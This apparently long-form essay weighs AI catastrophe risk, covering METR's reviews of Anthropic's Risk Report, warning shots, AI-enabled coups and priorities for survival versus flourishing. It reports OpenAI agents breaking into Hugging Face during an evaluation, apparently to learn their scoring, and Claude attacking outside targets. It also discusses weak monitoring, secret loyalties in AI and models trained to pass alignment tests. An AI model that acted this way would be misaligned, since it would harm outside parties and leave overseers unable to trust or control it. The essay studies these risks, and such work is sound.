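If an accident curve runs exactly along the British line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people add as much to the expected death toll as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000. Along the Dutch line, the larger accidents add only a tenth as much as the smaller ones. The aim of minimising expected deaths gives no reason to prefer the Dutch line's shape, so that line reflects an aversion to large disasters beyond what they add to the expected toll.

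Nobody designed these limits for human extinction, but extending the British line to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. The AI experts in the forecasting tournament gave a median equivalent to about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is over 300 million times higher. The British line also weights every death equally, and one that took account of lost future generations would have to be far stricter. The gap suggests either that AI is extraordinarily dangerous by industrial standards or that the standards can't sensibly be extended this far. An objector could add that people accept more risk when the benefits are larger, and that AI, unlike a chemical plant, could cure most diseases.

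### What METR's review covered

AI companies mostly rate their risks in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mixes the two measures in its argument about misalignment. It claims that *expected harm* from certain kinds of misalignment is low, that a dangerous kind of misalignment is very *unlikely*, and that catastrophic harm would probably be mitigated. It also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Without numbers, readers can't combine these claims into a probability of catastrophe or an expected loss. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the overall rating for misalignment rose to "low" from "very low" in the previous report.

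METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods could be relied on to detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

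This kind of reassurance can expire quickly. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, the next model may not be.

The review was also narrow. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review did not cover chemical and biological weapons, or how much of the future's value a failure would destroy. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in the same month, but the reviewers had started too early to benefit from it.

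A separate review, with much more access, covered the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its review of the equivalent section of the previous report, METR (2026) had accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

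In all three cases, METR accepted the conclusion and was more confident in it than in at least part of the company's argument. A reader who saw only the word "low" would learn little about how easily the estimate could change and nothing about how bad the remaining possibilities are.

### Can a disaster make the world safer?

People sometimes hope that a limited AI disaster will act as a *warning shot*, frightening companies and governments into preventing a worse one. Some past disasters have led to stricter rules. In the late 1950s and early 1960s the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, and in 1962 the United States began to require proof that new drugs work before companies could sell them. Other disasters have had less clear effects. Covid-19 killed far more people, but the members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement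 until May 2025, and the United States stayed out of it.

Whether a disaster leaves the world better or worse off can depend on the response. Suppose an AI disaster kills a million people and directly lowers the future's value by 0.1 percentage points. In the six-future example, a response that cuts the chance of takeover from 10% to 8% and spreads that probability over the other futures adds about 1.2 points, for a net gain of about 1.1. If governments instead rush to build military AI before their rivals, and the chance of takeover rises to 12%, the net loss is about 1.3 points. The event is a catastrophe under SB 53's definition in both cases.

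Even if the disaster led to a net gain, it would have been better for governments to adopt the same safety measures without a million deaths. People who count on a warning shot are also assuming that the first serious failure will be survivable.

The clearest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". No deaths have been reported, so it fell far below the casualty thresholds in the table of laws and frameworks.

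OpenAI then paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, on 7 August, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On 18 August, X-Risk Daily reports, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI" on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, was a witness, and his written evidence is *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

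Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that Anthropic also slowed some of its training to improve safety, and that some researchers and industry leaders came to think AI development overall should slow down soon. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, attributes their change of mind to the recent wave of incidents combined with an apparent acceleration in AI progress.

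It is hard to say how much the break-in itself achieved. OpenAI paused on 7 August after internal tests showed that Astra had made significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, and it might have done so without the break-in. AI abilities also kept growing. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A slowdown could still have lowered the risk if OpenAI used the time well, but Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is difficult to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

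People also have to agree on what a warning means. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had attacked outside targets were best explained by a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to the critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces. Fixing the setup is the right remedy if the setup caused the attacks, but it leaves most of the danger in place if the models' goals did.

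Like a bad result on a safety test, a warning shot can raise the probability of catastrophe that people report, even when it leads them to reduce the risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to align. If nobody changes course, the risk of takeover is 30% in the hard case and 2% in the easy case, or 16% on average. A warning shot has a 60% chance of happening in the hard case and a 10% chance in the easy one. If one happens, the probability of the hard case rises to 86% and the estimated risk of takeover to 26%. If people respond by cutting the risk by a quarter, the estimate falls to 19.5%. Forecasters would then report an increase from 16% to 19.5%, even though the response lowered the risk by 6.5 percentage points.

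## Which alignment problems look most urgent

A problem can threaten most of the future's value and still be a poor choice to work on next, because thousands of people already work on it or nobody knows how to make progress. Someone choosing an alignment project needs to know how much an extra year of work or an extra million dollars would change.

Such projects can score very differently on the two measures. Suppose that in the six-future example, one project cuts the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 5%, and the other futures gain those five percentage points in proportion to their probabilities. A second project changes no probabilities but raises the value of the mediocre lock-in from 0.4 to 0.49.

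| | Before | Halve takeover risk | Improve the mediocre lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.5575 | 0.5885 | 0.5890 |
| Chance of losing at least 90% | 15% | 10.3% | 15% |
| Chance of losing at least 50% | 50% | 47.2% | 50% |
| Chance of losing at least 10% | 70% | 68.3% | 70% |

Halving takeover risk adds about 0.031 to expected value, and improving the lock-in adds 0.0315. But improving the lock-in doesn't change the probability of catastrophe at any of the three thresholds, since a future worth 0.49 still loses 51% of the value. A funder who went by the probability of catastrophe would pay to halve takeover risk and ignore the lock-in, even if improving the lock-in cost a tenth as much.

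The example leaves out how hard each change would be to achieve. Halving takeover risk might take a scientific breakthrough, and improving a civilisation's permanent values might take the agreement of every major government.

### Six problems on both measures

We can do the same for six kinds of problem. We invented the effect sizes below to show which benefits each measure captures, so the order of the results is not a forecast. When a future becomes less likely, we divide the freed probability among the other futures in proportion to their existing probabilities.

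| Problem | Result of the work | Chance of losing at least 90% | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing takeover | Takeover falls from 10% to 5% | Falls 4.7 points | 3.1 points |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | Oppressive regime falls from 5% to 2.5% | Falls 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Keeping AI correctable | 10 of the 35 points of mediocre lock-in stay open | Rises 0.6 points | 2.2 points |
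| Choosing the values given to AI | A takeover leaves a future worth 0.08 instead of 0 | No change | 0.8 points |
| AI's moral reasoning | The mediocre and split futures each gain 0.05 | No change | 2.8 points |
| Treatment of digital minds | A tenth of the mediocre lock-ins are worth 0.4 instead of −1 | Falls 3.5 points | 4.9 points |

Preventing takeover does well on both measures as long as better futures replace the takeovers. That may not happen if AI companies solve alignment only in the narrow sense that their systems obey whoever controls them. If all five percentage points of probability removed from takeover went to the oppressive regime, expected value would rise by only a quarter of a point, and the chance of losing at least 90% would stay at 15%.

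Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could help a small group seize power. A coup normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people use, or a few people could have sole access to the systems best at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk.

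Some work helps against both coups by people and takeovers by AI. A test that reveals an AI's hidden goals should reveal a secret loyalty to a general as well as a plan of the AI's own. But making AI more obedient reduces takeover risk and also makes it more useful to an autocrat. Developers could instead train AI to refuse any order to seize power illegally, even an order from the developers themselves. Such a system would sometimes overrule its controllers, and it might do so in the wrong cases.

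How much a coup matters on each measure also depends on how the dictator rules. If the dictator let most people live well and the future were worth 0.3, moving one percentage point of probability from that regime to a near-best future would add 0.7 points of expected value, but it wouldn't change the chance of losing at least 90% of the future's value.

Keeping AI correctable lets people stop a system that is going wrong, which makes takeover less likely, and lets them change the values it serves. The table includes only the second benefit. In this example, a future that stays open has an average value of 0.62, compared with 0.4 for a mediocre lock-in. But a few of the open futures turn into oppressive regimes, so the chance of losing at least 90% of the future's value rises slightly. That rise would disappear if the same work also cut takeover risk by about 0.6 percentage points.

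Choosing AI's values could help even if nobody prevents a takeover. MacAskill suggests two aims. If alignment fails and an AI disempowers humanity, its values should still lead it to create a good future. If alignment succeeds, the AI should guide people towards "viatopia", his word for a society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The first aim could fail because whatever made the AI disobey its developers might also have damaged the good values they tried to give it.

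The programmer Wei Dai has long worried that AI will become much better at science and engineering than at philosophy. Developers can check whether a program runs, but nobody agrees on how to check a moral argument, so training AI to make good moral arguments is harder. People might then gain the power to settle moral questions permanently before they had reliable advice about them.

Dai has also argued that solving the most visible safety problems may do little good, or even harm. Company leaders might hold back a system with an obvious fault, then release it as soon as someone fixed the fault, which would leave less time to solve the problems they can't see. This argument would count against much of the work on takeover, the best-known danger. But it depends on the assumption that leaders would hold the system back. If they would release it anyway, fixing the fault is useful.

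Work on digital minds has the largest gain in the table because it prevents something worse than extinction. This gain depends on the assumption that, without the work, one in ten mediocre lock-ins would contain so much suffering that its value would be −1. If mistreatment only lowered the value of those futures from 0.4 to 0.2, preventing it would add 0.7 points, and the chance of losing at least 90% would not change.

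Protecting the interests of AI systems conflicts with keeping control of them. Developers correct AI systems by retraining them and shutting them down, which might wrong a system that has interests of its own. Giving AI systems property and votes early could make it easier for misaligned ones to gain power. Research into which systems can suffer avoids most of this conflict.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

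MacAskill, writing with the economist Philip Trammell, tries to estimate what extra effort would achieve. They use a framework that splits the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

value per dollar = (value ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ growth in resources) × (growth in resources ÷ dollars)

The three factors are *scale*, *tractability* and *neglectedness*. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars is a large increase for a field that spends two million but a tiny one for a field that spends a billion.

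MacAskill estimates that the flourishing problem is about 100 times as large as the survival problem, using a model that multiplies surviving by flourishing.

They guess that flourishing is also 10 to 100 times more neglected. Most people don't want to die, so they will demand more protection as the dangers become clearer. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over a trillion dollars for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that distant galaxies are put to their best use. The trillion-dollar figure is shaky, since officials use the $10 million to compare things like road-safety rules and governments spend far less on rare disasters. The more convincing point is that people will pay far more to survive than to ensure that distant galaxies are used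 well.

A crowded field can contain neglected problems. Many people work against autocracy, but MacAskill and Trammell point out that very few work on preventing AI-assisted military coups.

They think flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, though this is their least certain estimate. A foundation can stockpile masks or pay for alignment research without anyone's permission. Rules about AI rights or the ownership of space require governments to agree, and people who profit from AI may oppose giving it rights. Some of these questions will also come up late in the development of AI, when far more AI labour will be available to work on them and today's research may be out of date.

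They doubt that flourishing is hopeless because tractability generally varies less than the other two factors. If each doubling of resources solves another 10% of a typical problem, then each doubling solves 1% of a problem ten times less tractable, and solving 10% of it takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would need only one doubling to solve completely, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy.

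MacAskill and Trammell are more impressed by the history of AI safety. When there was almost nowhere to work on AI takeover, they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it. Researchers then found problems they could study in existing systems, and founders set up organisations that could use money and staff. MacAskill and Trammell expect the same to happen with flourishing. For example, rules about who may mine asteroids could set precedents for dividing up other star systems.

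If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, as they suggest, the next dollar does about 100 times as much good when spent on flourishing as on survival. Their ranges allow anything from 10 to 1,000 times. They conclude only that flourishing is at least comparable to survival, which is wise given how uncertain the inputs are. Someone who puts survival at 65% and flourishing at 50% gets a scale ratio of only 1.9, so the next dollar would do between 0.19 and 19 times as much good when spent on flourishing.

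### The EA Forum's debate in 2025

The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. For a week-long debate on the site in March 2025, Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, asked readers whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures where we survive.

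Readers cast 370 votes on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement that preventing extinction should come first. The forum's round-up, *Best of*, shows the final distribution as a picture, but an average of the votes would mean little because people disagreed about what they were voting on. In the statement, "our" referred to all intelligent life that originated on Earth. If an AI killed every human and went on to settle the galaxy, that would not count as extinction, so most work on AI takeover belonged on the "better futures" side.

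Many voters read it differently. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the definition and voted against putting extinction first, although he thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention. William Kiely ignored the definition, which he thought completely changed the meaning of the question, and voted fairly strongly in favour. Tremlett considered counting an AI takeover as extinction if the AI had no moral value. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about what had value would then also disagree about what counted as extinction.

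Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said in a comment on the announcement that his answer depended on how takeover was classified. He thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill nearly everyone within a century. He also ranked several outcomes from best to worst:

1. An enlightened human society that shares his moral outlook
2. Human control about as democratic as today's
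3. A human dictator
4. Human extinction, with other primates left alive
5. The destruction of all life on Earth
6. Takeover by misaligned AI

Greenblatt ranks AI takeover as worse than the destruction of all life because the AI might also displace aliens. On this ranking, preventing a takeover matters more than preventing extinction, and a dictator is bad but much better than either. Greenblatt gave only an order, so we can't use it to work out how many coups would be worth risking to prevent one takeover.

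The most common argument for prioritizing extinction risk was that better futures are harder to influence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Nick Laing expected the effects of future-focused work to fade almost completely within 20 years, and asked for examples of such work from 20 years ago that still mattered. He thought preventing a single disaster was more realistic.

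Other voters thought survival should come first because later generations could handle the remaining problems. Robi Rahman argued that dangerous new technologies are most likely to cause extinction in their early years, so people should get through those years first and improve the future afterwards. The best reply to this argument, which he also gave, is that superintelligence may shape the world's values in the same early period. If that effect is permanent, surviving would not give later generations the chance to improve those values.

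Tremlett was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists. Visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad to him now. Ozzie Gooen worried that shaping the future was partly a contest. If utilitarians secure 5% more of the universe for their aims, everyone else has 5% less. A gain in expected value by one moral standard could then be a loss by another, whereas preventing extinction is good on most moral views.

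Some voters prioritized better futures because they doubted that the future would be good. One compared digital minds to farmed animals and slaves, whom people have made suffer because it was useful. Another replied that the most useful digital mind might be one that finds bliss in its work. Someone who finds these arguments evenly balanced will see little expected value in survival alone, but a lot in improving how people treat digital minds.

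Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that many people who voted against putting extinction first would change their minds if they believed, as he did, that there was more than a 50% chance of extinction within five years. We can test this with the product of survival and flourishing, keeping flourishing at 10%:

| Chance of survival | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making flourishing perfect |
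|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 45 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 9 points |
| 5% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points |

At a 50% takeover risk, the flourishing problem is still nine times as large. A high takeover risk reduces the expected value of any work that helps only if we survive, but survival becomes the larger problem only when the chance of surviving falls below the level of flourishing. If someone expected surviving futures to be worth 90% of the best feasible one, that threshold would be a 10% risk.

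The five-year deadline helps Colbourn's argument more than the 50% figure does. A new field may take a decade to produce results, and MacAskill and Trammell accept that work on the most neglected parts of flourishing looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away. Also, if survival is very unlikely, the worlds that survive will probably be strange, where a war destroyed the chip factories or a coup stopped AI development, and plans made for an ordinary future may be useless there.

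The same work often serves both aims. Dan Keys compared AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because surviving it could leave you much worse off. A contributor to EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* thought that holding the debate was a mistake, because few projects clearly serve only one aim and talk of trading off extinction risk against better futures could alienate people who would otherwise support work that helps with both.

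### What a percentage point of survival is worth

People often compare projects by how many percentage points of risk they remove, but the value of removing a point is not fixed. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows this with a simple model in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*.

If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the centuries after it, which add up to *v*/*r*. Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, so the gain is

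*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value whether the risk was 50% or 1%. Removing a single percentage point is worth much more when the risk is low:

| Risk per century | Value of halving this century's risk | Value of removing one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 centuries | 0.02 centuries |
| 20% | 0.5 centuries | 0.05 centuries |
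| 2% | 0.5 centuries | 0.5 centuries |
| 1% | 0.5 centuries | 1 century |

A percentage point of risk reduction is worth less to a pessimist because the people it saves face the same high risk in the next century. This result depends on later centuries being no more valuable than this one. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times this century's value when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 times when it is 0.2%.

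We can use the same model to compare safety with quality. At a 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 0.1*v*, and making every century 10% better adds 0.4*v*. If only this century gets better, the improvement adds 0.08*v*, slightly less than the cut in risk does. So if both projects cost the same, someone who thinks better values will fade away, as Laing does, should prefer safety here, and someone who expects them to last should prefer to improve values.

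In Thorstad's model, reducing risk is worth much more if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, only about 0.1. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily risk of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

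However, a short period of danger raises the value of permanent improvements just as much as it raises the value of cutting risk. With two dangerous centuries, making every century 10% better is worth 64 centuries, still four times as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If we live in an unusually dangerous time, that is a reason to care more about the long term, but not by itself a reason to favour survival over flourishing.

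Many people who worry about takeover expect aligned AI to end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote as too difficult to address in one paper. If the argument is correct, preventing takeover would be very valuable, but an AI or government powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also lock in mediocre values.

Preventing AI takeover is worth less if nuclear war or engineered diseases would probably end civilisation soon afterwards. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) finds a similar effect in an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of reducing biological risks by 1%. On one of their three models, each year of human life saved would cost between $31 and $1,600, but they had left out other causes of extinction. Once Thorstad includes a total risk of 20%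 a century, the range becomes $12,500 to $625,000, because many of the lives saved from a pandemic would be lost to something else.

### How priorities have shifted since

The forum returned to the subject in April 2026, when *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced a week on MacAskill and Moorhouse's essays. A month later, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a wider change. A decade earlier, longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, had mostly tried to prevent extinction. Hutchinson thought many were now more concerned that a small group of people would use AI to take power.

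There are good reasons for such a shift. AI systems understood human goals better than many people had expected. AI was also advancing fast enough to outpace governments, but slowly enough for ambitious people to see what was coming and make plans. Hutchinson also thought the US government had become less respectful of the separation of powers and unusually hostile to safety laws.

Hutchinson also suspected that power concentration was getting attention partly for weaker reasons. People had seen the leaders of AI companies compete for power, which made the danger vivid, and power concentration is easier to build a coalition around because fewer people find extinction plausible. The post came out two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so some of its optimism about alignment may be out of date.

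MacAskill replied that he saw a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 to stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching other stars. He thought an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation was more than 50% likely, though one with *predictable* effects was less likely. He expects humans to survive most AI takeovers, and AI to settle space after essentially all of them, so he sees AI safety as mainly about who guides the future.

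He also reported a survey from the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. The survey had only 16 respondents, all self-selected. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on reasoning and decision-making tied for third with governance after human-level AI arrives. Biological risks came fifth, the character of AI systems sixth, and their wellbeing and rights seventh.

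MacAskill guessed that effective altruists and AI safety researchers still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled concentration of power. That gap may explain the survey result, because respondents were choosing where to send one more highly capable person. They could rank power concentration first even if they believed takeover was the larger danger.
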